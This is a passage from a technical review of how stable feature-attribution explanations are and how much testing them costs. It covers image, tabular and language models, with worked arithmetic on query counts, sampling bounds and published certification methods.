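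One of their three measures, which they call agreement, tolerates small shifts. It averages each map over windows of 3 by 3 pixels, rescales it so that its values add up to 1, and compares how the two maps distribute importance over the image. Identical maps score 1. The table gives the agreement for a ResNet50 network on the skin lesions:

| | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG compression | Speckle noise |
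|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

SmoothGrad was more stable under attack, while Grad-CAM++ was more stable under all three natural corruptions. The rankings were the same when measured by structural similarity. By Euclidean distance, SmoothGrad was more stable in every test except lower contrast, where Grad-CAM++ was slightly ahead. The ranking of two other methods also reversed for a vision transformer on the same images. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, had slightly higher agreement than LibraGrad under attack (0.87 against 0.84) but much lower agreement under JPEG compression (0.59 against 0.79).

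Repetto and colleagues do not describe filtering out images whose predictions changed in the natural corruption tests. The ResNet50's accuracy on skin lesions fell from 91 to 77 percent under JPEG compression and to 73 percent under speckle noise, so some of the maps probably changed because the diagnosis did. But changed diagnoses can't explain the whole reversal, because Grad-CAM++ had its largest lead under lower contrast, which hardly affected accuracy.

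SmoothGrad's scores are suspiciously constant. Its structural similarity was also 0.61 or 0.62 in all four tests. This would be expected if most of the difference came from the random noise that SmoothGrad adds on every run and very little from the changes to the image. Repeated runs on unchanged images would have settled the question, but Repetto and colleagues report none. If the noise is the cause, averaging over a larger number of noisy copies would raise SmoothGrad's scores and might remove the reversal.

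### Moving applicants towards real neighbours

For tables, a tester can create new records that stay close to the "data surface", the part of the space of possible inputs where real records lie. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* does this in four steps:

1. Divide the available records into groups of about ten and pick the most central record of each group.
2. Find the group that an applicant belongs to, and choose at random one of the central records closest to that group's own.
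3. Move the applicant's numbers a small part of the way towards that record, by default about 5 percent.
4. Copy each of that record's categories with a small probability, by default also 5 percent.

For a numerical column, the new value is

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - a)\,x + a\,x_M$$

where $x$ is the applicant's value, $x_M$ is the central record's value and $a$ is the fraction. Suppose the applicant earns 2,400 euros a month and has been in the job for four years, and the central record shows 3,000 euros and ten years. With $a$ = 0.05 for both columns, the copy earns 2,430 euros and has been in the job for 4.3 years. Income and experience rise together, as they often do among real people.

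The paper compares this procedure with ordinary noise on eight public datasets. The ordinary procedure adds independent noise to the numbers and replaces categories at random. Both procedures had to keep the predicted class unchanged in at least 95 percent of copies on average. The explanation combined the rankings from DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation.

Explanations were more stable when the copies stayed near the data surface. The paper requires a good stability measure to give higher scores near the surface, so this result is not independent evidence that the procedure is better. Smaller changes may also explain part of the difference. If a central record is half a standard deviation away in some column, a 5 percent step towards it changes that column by 0.025 standard deviations, half the default size of the random noise.

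It is more useful to compare how well each version warns of a difficult case. The paper measured how well stability scores separate records on which three networks agree from records on which they disagree, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The group's later study used much the same check.

| Dataset | Near the data surface | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
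| Bank | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Home-equity credit | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Cancer | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Beans | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Ocean | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| White wine | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The networks never disagreed on the eighth dataset, which was about mushrooms. The realistic copies did better on five datasets, though only slightly on the bank data. Independent noise gave a clearly better warning on the census data. Unrealistic copies can evidently reveal something about real cases, perhaps because they come closer to the boundary where the networks begin to disagree.

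The paper doesn't rank the three explanation methods separately under each version, so it can't show whether realistic copies would lead a bank to choose a different method.

### The case for artificial perturbations

A tester who adds artificial noise knows exactly what changed and can increase the noise step by step. Repetto and colleagues raised the limit of their attack from 1/255 to 16/255 per pixel and found that the explanations moved further from the originals. Another team can repeat such a test without access to the original team's cameras or customers.

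Some real errors also look like artificial noise. A clerk who types 4,200 euros instead of 2,400 changes only one column, and the resulting applicant may be implausible. The model will still process the application, and the bank will still send an explanation. An attacker has even less reason to keep inputs realistic, as long as nobody notices the change.

If a worst-case test proves an upper limit on how much an explanation can change, that limit holds for all such errors up to a given size, whatever their pattern. It does not hold for changes outside the neighbourhood tested. A guarantee for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, for example, does not cover the photograph of the railings after the camera has moved.

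Realistic tests depend on less obvious assumptions. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's 20-pixel shift changed nearly all the predictions, and they suspect the cause was the black border it left, which no real camera produces. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* removes strongly correlated columns before making perturbed copies, which avoids much of the problem that realistic copies are meant to solve. The paper's procedure also makes unusual applicants more like typical ones. Because it copies categories one at a time, it could still give a 30-year-old the employment status "retired".

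### Matching the test to the use

A lender that wants to know whether similar applicants get the same reasons should start with pairs of similar applicants from its own files. If it has too few such pairs, it can create altered copies of applicants that stay close to the patterns in its real data, and have someone who knows the customers check a sample for applicants who could not exist. To test the effect of typing errors or rounding, it should change one column at a time by amounts that such errors produce in practice.

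A hospital that receives images from several clinics needs contrast and compression tests at the levels those clinics use. If the camera or the patient can move, it needs rotations and shifts as well, with the maps realigned. A search for the most damaging perturbation is the right test when someone might gain from a misleading explanation, such as a vendor who wants a biased model to pass an audit. Simple random noise is enough for a developer who only wants to check that a new version of the software hasn't made explanations less stable. (For text, paraphrases take the place of rotations and shifts.)

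Sometimes a tester can record the variation directly. A clinic could photograph the same skin lesion twice, a few minutes apart, align the photographs, and compare the model's explanations for them. The tester then doesn't have to guess how such photographs differ in practice, although a few dozen pairs would probably miss rare problems.

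## What does the testing cost, and how can the cost be reduced?

A robustness test is expensive because every altered copy needs its own explanation, and a single explanation may need thousands of runs of the model. For *n* inputs, *m* copies of each input and *q* model queries per explanation, the total number of queries is

$$C = n \times (m + 1) \times q$$

Agarwal and colleagues used 100 inputs with 50 altered copies of each. They explained each unaltered input as well as its copies, which makes 100 × 51 = 5,100 explanations. They gave LIME 1,000 samples per explanation, so testing LIME on one model took 5.1 million queries.

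Producing the same 5,100 explanations takes far more computation with some methods than with others. The table is based on settings from earlier sections and the 500 samples that Agarwal and colleagues used for SHAP.

| Explanation method | Queries per explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1 | 5,100 |
| SmoothGrad with 50 noisy versions | 50 | 255,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 | 102,000 to 1.5 million |
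| Kernel SHAP with 500 samples | 500 | 2.6 million |
| LIME with 1,000 samples | 1,000 | 5.1 million |
| LIME with 15,000 samples | 15,000 | 76.5 million |

The gradient methods also need a backward pass for each query, which roughly triples the computation. LIME with 1,000 samples still takes hundreds of times more computation than plain gradients.

If a small credit model takes a thousandth of a second per query, 5.1 million queries take 85 minutes. If each query takes a full second, as it can with a large language model, they take 59 days on one machine. Comparisons multiply the number of queries. Agarwal and colleagues tested two models on each of three datasets, so LIME alone required about 30 million queries.

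Discarding copies with a changed label adds relatively few queries if the tester does it before generating any explanations. Suppose 85 percent of copies change their label and the tester wants 50 that don't. The tester then needs about 333 copies, and checking their labels takes 333 queries. Running LIME on all 333 copies first would take 333,000 queries, most of them on copies that are later discarded.

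### Times on real hardware

On an ordinary graphics card, a test of this size can take two minutes or half a day. *Extremal Contours* (2025) timed several explanation methods for images on an NVIDIA RTX 3090. Multiplying the times per image by 5,100 gives the length of a full test:

| Method | Seconds per image | 5,100 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.020 | 1.7 minutes |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.032 | 2.7 minutes |
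| Integrated gradients | 0.099 | 8.4 minutes |
| Smooth Mask | 6.08 | 8.6 hours |
| Extremal Contour | 8.6 | 12.2 hours |

The two slow methods search for the region of the image that matters most. Extremal Contour takes about 1,000 steps to find an outline, and the search starts again for every copy.

Robustness tests on tabular data are usually fast enough to be practical. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports how long each method takes to explain a whole tabular test set: under 0.1 seconds for gradient times input, about 2 seconds for integrated gradients, 15 seconds for LIME and 33 seconds for a version of SHAP that uses the network's internals. Explaining 50 copies of every record would take about 5 seconds, 2 minutes, 13 minutes and 28 minutes, respectively.

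The same paper also reports a faithfulness test that deletes the features ranked most important, retrains the model and measures the loss of accuracy. The test took 200 rounds of retraining and about seven hours on a much more powerful card. For a small model, a robustness test can therefore be one of the less compute-intensive checks.

### More inputs or more copies?

A tester who only wants the average score of a method can often get a more precise answer without spending more. Suppose the true scores of different applicants vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the distances for copies of one applicant vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the overall average is then

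$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{n} + \frac{0.2^2}{n \, m}}$$

Testing 100 applicants with 50 copies each takes 5,100 explanations, and so does testing 850 applicants with five copies each. The uncertainty is 0.030 in the first design and 0.011 in the second. Extra copies barely reduce it because most of it comes from the choice of applicants.

Using five copies per applicant instead of 50 works only for estimating averages. Five copies give a poor estimate of how stable any one applicant's explanation is, and the largest change among them will usually be smaller than the largest among 50.

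Testers can also do fewer repeated runs on an unchanged input. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* varied the number of runs used to compute its stability score and found that the score changed little for the explanation methods LIME, SHAP and DiCE. Five runs were mostly enough, but on one dataset they overstated how clearly the features were separated. A tester could start with ten runs instead of 50 and add more only where the result is close to a pass mark.

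### Faster explanations

Testing also takes less time if each explanation is faster to compute. *GRAIL* (2026) explains models of time series, such as heart recordings. Its full version performs an exact game-theoretic calculation that takes 2.7 to 12.5 seconds per recording. A faster version uses a trained network to produce the explanation in 9 to 35 milliseconds. For 5,100 explanations, the full version would take about 4 to 18 hours and the faster version at most three minutes.

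However, the fast version is a different explanation method, so its stability score is weak evidence of how stable the slow one is. *GRAIL* measured the difference for a still faster version, which skips the step of covering parts of the signal and querying the classifier. Switching from the full calculation to this version lowered max-sensitivity from 0.76 to 0.37 and from 0.22 to 0.05 on two sets of real recordings, but raised it from 0.68 to 1.00 and from 0.85 to 1.07 on two artificial datasets. *GRAIL* does not apply these results even to its other fast version, which covers parts of the signal and so responds to the classifier as well as to the signal.

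A hospital should therefore test whichever version of the explanations it shows doctors. If doctors see the slow explanations, testing the fast version would save time but wouldn't measure how robust the slow ones are.

### Why more features cost more

A method that only queries the model must infer each feature's contribution from the outputs. LIME's linear model has one coefficient per feature and a constant, so without further assumptions it needs at least 21 queries for a loan table with 20 columns. If it treated every value in a 224-by-224 colour photograph as a feature, it would need at least 150,529. Computing a plain gradient takes one backward pass in either case.

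The computation needed for exact SHAP values grows even faster, because it covers every subset of the features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, 20 have about a million and 30 have about a billion. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five explanation methods on data with known correct explanations, and found exact methods infeasible beyond ten features. Explanations also got worse as the number of features grew, and LIME's worsened the most. Alkhonini and Fkih conclude that a sound evaluation has to repeat the whole experiment with several random seeds, which multiplies the computation again.

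Grouping pixels reduces the number of queries. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels turn the photograph into 196 features, so LIME needs only a few hundred or a few thousand queries. The resulting explanation is coarser and cannot show where inside a patch the important detail lies.

The number of features also affects how many copies some tests need. Estimating an average over random copies takes no more copies for a photograph than for a loan, provided the distances vary equally. Finding the worst case gets much harder with more features, because there are more possible copies to search. If a tester may only raise or lower each feature by a fixed amount, a row in a 20-column table has about a million possible copies, while the number for the photograph has more than 45,000 digits.

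Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could not use gradients to find the worst copy, because most explanation methods do not provide a usable derivative of the explanation. They instead used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a fast statistical model to the results so far and next tries a copy for which that model predicts a high ratio. They limited the search to 200 tries per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, but testing 100 digits still took up to 20,000 explanations per gradient method and up to 4,000 for LIME. They considered it prohibitive to repeat the search on many full-size photographs.

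Producing suitable copies of an input can take longer than explaining them. Kiourti and colleagues train an image generator for each input, which takes about 46 seconds for an image of 32 by 32 pixels and about three minutes for one of 224 by 224. For 100 of the larger images, the training takes about five hours before the first explanation is computed. By comparison, 50 explanations by integrated gradients would take five seconds at 0.1 seconds each. The tester can reuse the copies for every explanation method, but not for another model, because the model's outputs guide the generator's training.

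Kiourti and colleagues also tried an older measure, based on the smallest change to the important features that makes the model misclassify the input. At the default settings, the calculation ran for hours without finishing, so they reduced the number of samples for the small images and had to leave the measure out for the chest X-rays.

### What fifty clean copies rule out

Suppose a bank makes 50 copies of an application and the main reason for refusal stays the same in all of them. If the reason would change in a share *p* of all possible copies, the chance of seeing no change in *N* random copies is $(1-p)^N$. The largest *p* that still leaves this chance at 5 percent is

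$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

If all 50 copies are clean, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For *N* clean copies, this upper bound is approximately 3/*N*. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent takes 299 clean copies, and ruling out 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

Combining applicants gives a better estimate of the average failure rate, but not of any one applicant's rate. If the bank tests 50 copies for each of 100 applicants and none of the 5,000 copies shows a change, the average failure rate is probably below 0.06 percent. But an applicant with a failure rate of 5 percent would still show no change in all 50 copies about 8 percent of the time.

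Measuring a rare failure rate is harder than ruling out a common one. The relative standard error of an estimate from *N* random copies is

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,N}}$$

To estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a typical error of 10 percent, *N* has to be about 10 million. The tester would then expect about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10. If each explanation takes 1,000 queries, testing one input takes 10 billion queries, or about 116 days at a millisecond per query.

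### A search that breeds bad copies

Huang and colleagues designed SAFARI to find rare failures without drawing that many copies. It uses a genetic search to find the worst case and a sampling procedure called subset simulation to estimate how common failures are. Both require only running the model and the explanation method, so they also work for LIME and SHAP.

The genetic search gives each copy a fitness score:

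$$\text{fitness}(x') = I(x') \times D\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big)$$

$D$ is the distance between the two explanations. $I$ is 1 if the model still predicts the original label and −1 if it does not. A copy with a very different explanation therefore scores well only if its label has stayed the same. In each round, the search swaps half of the pixels between pairs of high-scoring copies and alters some others at random. With 1,000 copies per round and up to 500 rounds, the search can require as many as 500,000 explanations per image.

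It finds larger changes than random sampling does with the same amount of computation, so its local Lipschitz estimate was also higher, by a factor of 5 on handwritten digits, 8 on CIFAR-10 and 18 on faces.

A tester can probably use fewer explanations. On a face image, the distance levelled off after about 300 rounds, and using more than 500 copies per round brought no significant improvement. If both findings hold when combined, 150,000 explanations would work nearly as well as 500,000. LIME with 1,000 samples would still need 150 million queries for one image, so a tester would have to settle for a much smaller search.

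### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Subset simulation relies on the fact that a small probability is a product of larger ones. A chance of 1 in 100,000 equals 0.1 multiplied by itself five times, and a few thousand copies are enough to estimate each factor of 0.1. Huang and colleagues count a copy as a failure if it keeps its label but its explanation has a correlation below 0.4 with the original. The procedure works towards that limit in stages:

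1. Draw 2,500 random copies and explain them all.
2. Keep the tenth with the worst explanations, and note the correlation that separates them from the rest, perhaps 0.9.
3. Start random walks from these 250 copies. Each step proposes a slightly different copy, explains it, and moves there only if its correlation is also below 0.9. After 250 steps, a walk has usually reached a practically new copy.
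4. When there are 2,500 copies again, keep the worst tenth of them. The limit might now be 0.8.
5. Continue until the limit reaches 0.4, then multiply the shares from all the stages.

The relative error depends on the number of stages. If $P_i$ is the share that passes stage *i* and *N* is the number of copies per stage, then

$$\delta^2 \approx \sum_i \frac{1 - P_i}{P_i \, N}$$

This calculation assumes that the walks are long enough to make the new copies nearly independent. Each stage with a share of 0.1 adds 9/*N* to the squared relative error, so five stages add 45/*N*. For a relative error of 10 percent, *N* must be 4,500, so the five stages need 22,500 copies instead of 10 million.

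However, that count leaves out the walks, where each step requires an explanation of the proposed copy to determine whether to move there. Four of the five stages each need 4,050 new copies, and each copy is reached by a 250-step walk. The test therefore needs about 4.1 million explanations, a reduction of 60 percent rather than 99.8 percent.

Huang and colleagues also seem to count only the finished copies when they compare the procedure with plain sampling. The table column that includes the walks is an estimate from their settings. Each row compares the two procedures at the same error.

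| Images | Copies that fail | Copies in subset simulation | Explanations, including walks | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | nearly half | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Digits | 1 in 210,000 | 15,000 | about 2.8 million | 11 million |
| Faces | 1 in 45 trillion | 35,000 | about 7.3 million | 930 trillion |

For CIFAR-10, failures are so common that the procedure saves no computation over plain sampling. For digits, it cuts the computation to about a quarter. For faces, it estimates a failure rate that plain sampling could not. The estimates had a relative error of about 14 percent for digits and 22 percent for faces, which is accurate enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

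Huang and colleagues checked the procedure against 100 million random copies of a digit, and the two estimates agreed closely. The comparison is rough at the lowest failure rates in that check, where 100 million copies would contain only one to four failures. The same check isn't possible for the faces.

### Limits on how far an explanation can move

A mathematical proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can greatly change an explanation could replace this sampling. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, try to prove this. They replace a method's explanation with its average over all inputs within radius *r* of the original input, much as SmoothGrad does.

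For two neighbouring inputs, the two balls of radius *r* overlap. The shared region contributes the same explanations to both averages, so only the rest can make them differ. From this, Wang and Kong derive a lower limit on the cosine similarity between the two averages:

$$T = \frac{\lVert h(x) \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h(x) \rVert^2 + M^2 \, V_U^2 / V_S^2}}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the averaged explanation, $M$ is the maximum length of a single explanation, $V_S$ is the volume of one ball, and $V_U$ is the volume in only one of the two balls. The calculation works for any network and doesn't need second derivatives, which would take too much computation for large images.

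The resulting limits on cosine similarity are weak. For integrated gradients, they ranged from 0.30 to 0.64 on handwritten digits and from 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet. With a limit of 0.3, the explanation can still turn by 73 degrees.

The formula also appears to be wrong. For example, a model with one input that outputs −|*x*| has a gradient of 1 for negative inputs and −1 for positive ones. With a radius of 1, the averaged gradient is 0.95 at *x* = −0.95 and −0.95 at *x* = 0.95. These two explanations have opposite signs, so their cosine similarity is −1, but the formula gives a lower bound of 0.45.

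The error is that the formula assumes a change at right angles to the original explanation. A change that points partly backwards lowers the similarity further. Whenever the formula gives less than 0.71, the argument allows a change longer than the explanation itself, so it can't rule out even a complete reversal. All the published values for digits and ImageNet are below 0.71.

Wang and Kong attacked the digits 200,000 times for each combination of settings and never got below the limit. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but the evidence comes from a search, and the guarantee was meant to make searching unnecessary.

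The computing time is also unclear. They report a default of 100,000 samples and a running time of about 15 seconds per ImageNet photograph on an RTX 3090. At the speed *Extremal Contours* reports for the same card, computing 100,000 integrated gradients maps would take nearly three hours. The 15 seconds therefore probably covers far fewer samples or leaves out part of the work.

### A guarantee about the prediction

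Other guarantees concern whether the model's prediction holds when features are added to those the explanation selected. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives the example of a goldfish photograph. SHAP selects the most important quarter of the image, and the model still predicts "goldfish" from that quarter alone. Adding one more patch changes the prediction to "axolotl", so the selected quarter poorly explains the original prediction.

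The test of Xue and colleagues checks each explanation separately, rather than comparing the explanations of two neighbouring inputs. Suppose a photograph shows two goldfish, and a method highlights the left one in the original and the right one in an almost identical copy. The method fails an ordinary robustness test because the two explanations differ. But both explanations pass the test of Xue and colleagues if either fish is enough to keep the prediction the same, whichever other parts of the image the model is given.

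Checking every possible addition is out of the question. They divide each image into 64 patches, so an explanation that selects 16 leaves 48 others, with about 281 trillion combinations. Their solution is to change the model. The new model runs the old one on many versions of the image, in each of which a patch stays visible with probability λ, and averages the results. Adding one patch to the selection can only affect the share λ of versions in which that patch is visible, so it changes each class's probability by at most λ. The prediction is then safe as long as the number of added patches does not exceed

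$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely classes when the model sees only the selected patches. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 and λ = 1/8, the result is 3.4, so no three additional patches can change the prediction. With λ = 1/2, the result is 0.85, which guarantees nothing.

An exact average over independent random masks would need 2⁶⁴ runs of the model. Xue and colleagues link the masks so that only 64 different ones can occur, while each patch is still visible in the right share of them. A guarantee therefore requires 64 runs, compared with 50,000 for 50 LIME explanations.

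The savings in the test come at a price in use:

- Every prediction now takes 64 runs instead of one. Explaining the new model by LIME with 1,000 samples takes 64,000 runs.
- The guarantee applies only to the new model, which Xue and colleagues first had to train further on partly hidden images.
- Accuracy falls as λ gets smaller, because the model sees less of each image. The loss was greatest for ResNet50 and milder for transformers.
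- The guarantee is very cautious. At λ = 1/8 it can never cover more than four of the 64 patches, while a search for damaging additions often found none until it had added up to half the image.

Some models already average many runs for other reasons, so much of this computation is already done. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) explains text classifiers that base each prediction on many random subsets of the words. It reuses the results of those runs to calculate the explanation in 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per text. Calculating a related guarantee about detecting an attack on the text takes another 0.19 to 0.36 seconds. These times exclude the runs that produced the prediction.

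### Accepting a small margin of error

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, gave up the demand that no addition may change the prediction. They ask instead in what share of cases the prediction survives when someone adds up to *r* features, and call this share soft stability. It requires no change to the model, because random samples can estimate it. To be within ε of the true share with probability 1 − δ, the tester needs

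$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. For an error of 10 percentage points and a confidence of 90 percent, both ε and δ are 0.1, and the formula gives ln(20)/0.02 = 149.8, or 150 samples. An error of 5 points takes 600 samples and an error of 1 point about 15,000. Each sample takes a single model query.

If the prediction stays the same in 135 of 150 samples, for example, the estimate is 90 percent and the true share is probably between 80 and 100 percent. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of features, so 150 queries would be enough for a loan application or a photograph.

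Jin and colleagues divided each photograph into 196 patches, and each explanation selected a quarter of them. On image models, explanations from LIME and SHAP were more stable than those from gradient methods, and all of them were more stable than random selections. On a language model, the methods were hard to tell apart. The guarantees of Xue and colleagues cover only a few added patches, but soft stability still gave informative results when the added patches covered about half the image.

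Soft stability works on the original model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. Jin and colleagues found that a little smoothing, with at least half of the patches visible on average, often raised stability further with little loss of accuracy.

Random sampling can miss rare failures. Jin and colleagues also describe a shortcut for "hard" stability. If the prediction stays the same in all of 22 samples, then with 90 percent confidence at most 10 percent of the possible additions change it. The arithmetic is the same as for the bank's 50 clean copies, and it doesn't rule out an addition that changes the prediction. They acknowledge that a statistical guarantee may not be enough where someone is deliberately looking for a failure.

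Small additions have little effect on the estimate either. With 147 unselected patches and *r* = 10, about 93 percent of all possible additions contain exactly ten patches, because there are far more ways to choose ten than to choose one. The test could therefore miss a patch that changes the prediction on its own, like the one in the goldfish photograph, if its effect disappears when other patches are added with it. Jin and colleagues mention an alternative that estimates the share separately for each number of added patches and reports the lowest. It would catch such a case, but would require 150 samples for each number.

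The formula for *N* also applies to ordinary robustness tests that count successes, such as the share of nearby applications for which a bank's two main reasons stay the same. Each sample in these tests is a whole explanation. If LIME uses 1,000 queries per explanation, testing 150 nearby applications and the original takes 151,000 queries. Testing the usual 50 guarantees an error of no more than 17 points.

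The formula has to hold for every possible share, so it is too conservative when the share is close to 100 percent. If the two reasons stay the same for 95 percent of nearby applications, an estimate from 150 copies will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true share.

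## How does the testing carry over to large language models?

A large language model (LLM) continues a text, called a prompt, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Testers can change the input, explain the output again and compare the explanations, as they do for images and tables. But they can't add a little noise to a word, the output is a text instead of a label, and the model may answer the same prompt differently on each run.

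### From a label to a text

A feature attribution explains a number, such as a classifier's score for "husky". An LLM that writes a paragraph has no single score of this kind. One substitute is the log-probability of the original answer:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before $y_t$. A word in the prompt counts as important if removing it lowers this sum. But the sum depends on the exact wording of the answer. If removing a word lowers the log-probability by 0.05 per token, a 100-token answer becomes about 150 times less likely, although the model might now give the same answer in other words. Many testers avoid this problem by asking questions with one-word answers.

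Most LLMs also choose each token partly at random. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that the guarantees behind SHAP's rule, such as a score of zero for a feature with no effect, assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input. If a tester runs a loan prompt once with an irrelevant word and once without it, and the model happens to approve the first time and refuse the second, the word gets credit for the approval. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to 0 removes most of this variation. At any higher setting, testers need repeated runs on an unchanged prompt as a control, even more than they do for LIME.

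The rule of discarding copies whose prediction changed still works for short answers. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), an LLM labelled 1,000 work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. With three rewordings of the instructions, 89, 87 and 84 percent of the labels matched the originals, so a robustness test would discard between 11 and 16 percent of the copies. For longer answers, someone has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing before the tester can apply the rule.

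### Which rewrites keep the meaning?

Testers mostly change prompts in five ways:

- typing errors, such as swapped or missing letters;
- synonyms for single words;
- paraphrases of whole sentences, often by another LLM or by translation into a second language and back;
- a different order of words, sentences or answer options;
- different formatting, or an irrelevant sentence added around the request.

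Any of these perturbations can change the meaning of the text. If a loan file states that the applicant "missed two payments", then "failed to make two payments" is a fair paraphrase, but "was late with two payments" describes a more reliable applicant. Reordering can suggest that an applicant missed a payment before losing a job, when it happened afterwards.

Researchers can estimate how often rewrites keep the meaning of a prompt, though they can't prove that any given one did. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how LLMs weigh harms, had one model rewrite 285 prompts. The study dropped every rewrite that either of two judges rejected on any criterion, without looking at how the tested models answered. The researchers then read 50 of the remaining 262 and found no change of meaning. If they chose the 50 at random, up to 13 of the 262 could still be faulty, at 95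 percent confidence. That many faulty rewrites would hardly affect an average over all prompts, but a worst-case search will tend to pick them out.

The task also determines which parts of the meaning must stay the same. Two versions of a complaint can report the same facts in different tones. A model that sorts complaints by product should treat them alike, while one that detects angry customers should not.

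Once the text has been paraphrased, the tester has to match the words of the two versions before comparing their scores. This is like realigning a saliency map after rotating the photograph, but harder, because a paraphrase may replace one word with three or drop it.

### Attributions to words and turns

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, ran the largest recent test of word attributions. They removed one word at a time and recorded how far the probability of the predicted label fell:

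$$\text{Imp}(w_i) = P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(\hat{y} \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label and $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $w_i$. They compared four LLMs, of 7 to 70 billion parameters, with BERT and RoBERTa, two older, much smaller models for classifying text. They applied 18 kinds and strengths of perturbation to 200 texts from each of three collections: short comments on films, news items and full film reviews. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the most important word changed.

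| Perturbation | BERT and RoBERTa | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 83% | 20% |
| Shuffling nearby words | 69% | 22% |
| Synonyms; translation into German and back | about 3% | about 2% |
| Average of all types | 47% | 12.5% |

The largest LLM had the lowest flip rate, 8.3 percent, compared with about 15 percent for the two smallest. The LLMs still did better when Zhang and colleagues counted only copies whose label had not changed.

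Part of that lead may come from the scoring. Suppose the probability of an LLM's answer is so close to 100 percent that the software reports it as 100 percent whichever word is missing. Every word then scores 0. Zhang and colleagues break ties in favour of the leftmost word, so the first word would count as the most important in both versions, and the explanation would look perfectly stable. Checking that the label stayed the same does not rule this out.

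Some flips are also unavoidable. The test deleted 5, 10 or 20 percent of the words, so on average it deleted the most important word in about 12 percent of cases. These cases could account for more than half of the LLMs' flip rate for deletion.

The 3 percent figure for synonyms and translation is weak evidence that explanations are robust to real paraphrasing. It would be encouraging, since these changes are the most likely to keep the meaning, but it is hard to reconcile with the other rows unless the translated texts were nearly identical to the originals.

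Other studies found larger effects. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) traces an unsafe answer to the conversation turns that led to it. Paraphrasing every user turn lowered the method's F1 score, which combines finding the right turns with not flagging wrong ones, from 61.9 to 46.9. The correlation between the turns' scores before and after paraphrasing was only 0.42. The test data mark which turns contain the evidence, so the drop in F1 means the explanations became less accurate as well as different, provided the paraphrases preserved that evidence. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) reports a milder effect for SHAP explanations of BERT. On short film comments, paraphrasing lowered a consistency score from 0.110 to 0.095.

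### Explanations that a model writes about itself

An LLM can also explain its own answer in a single query, but nothing guarantees that the explanation matches whatever produced the answer. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested self-explanations on record matching, where a model decides whether two records, such as camera listings from two shops, describe the same thing. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets, three of them newly made so that the models could not have seen them in training.

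Teofili and colleagues asked each model to give, in one reply, a yes-or-no answer, an importance score for every field or word, and a counterfactual, meaning an altered pair of records that would reverse the answer. They tried a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a prompt with ten worked examples. They measured stability by Kendall's rank correlation between the field rankings that two of these prompts produced for the same pair of records.

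For Claude and Llama, the correlation was often between 0 and 0.5. For ChatGPT-5, it averaged about 0.6. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.6 means that one in five pairs of fields switches order, and a correlation of 0 means that half do. The temperature was 0, so random sampling probably explains little of the disagreement.

This test did not change the records, so it resembles changing LIME's settings more than perturbing an input. It does not show whether two nearly identical pairs of records would get similar self-explanations.

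To measure faithfulness, Teofili and colleagues removed the features that an explanation ranked highest, from the top 10 percent up to the top 90 percent, and tracked the model's accuracy. The score is the area under that curve, so lower is better. For counterfactuals, they counted how often the proposed change really reversed the answer. They ran the same checks on three conventional methods:

- LEMON adapts LIME to record matching.
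- CERTA copies values from a third record until the answer flips.
- MINUN looks for the shortest edit that flips the answer.

| | Self-explanations | Conventional methods and Ellmer |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, fields (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Faithfulness, words (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.31 | below 0.1 |
| Counterfactuals that worked, fields | 63 to 81% | 82 to 100% |

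The tests favored the conventional methods. LEMON finds important features by removing them, and the faithfulness test also removes features. CERTA's counterfactuals worked every time, as expected, because CERTA keeps changing a record until the answer flips. This is still an advantage for someone who needs a working counterfactual.

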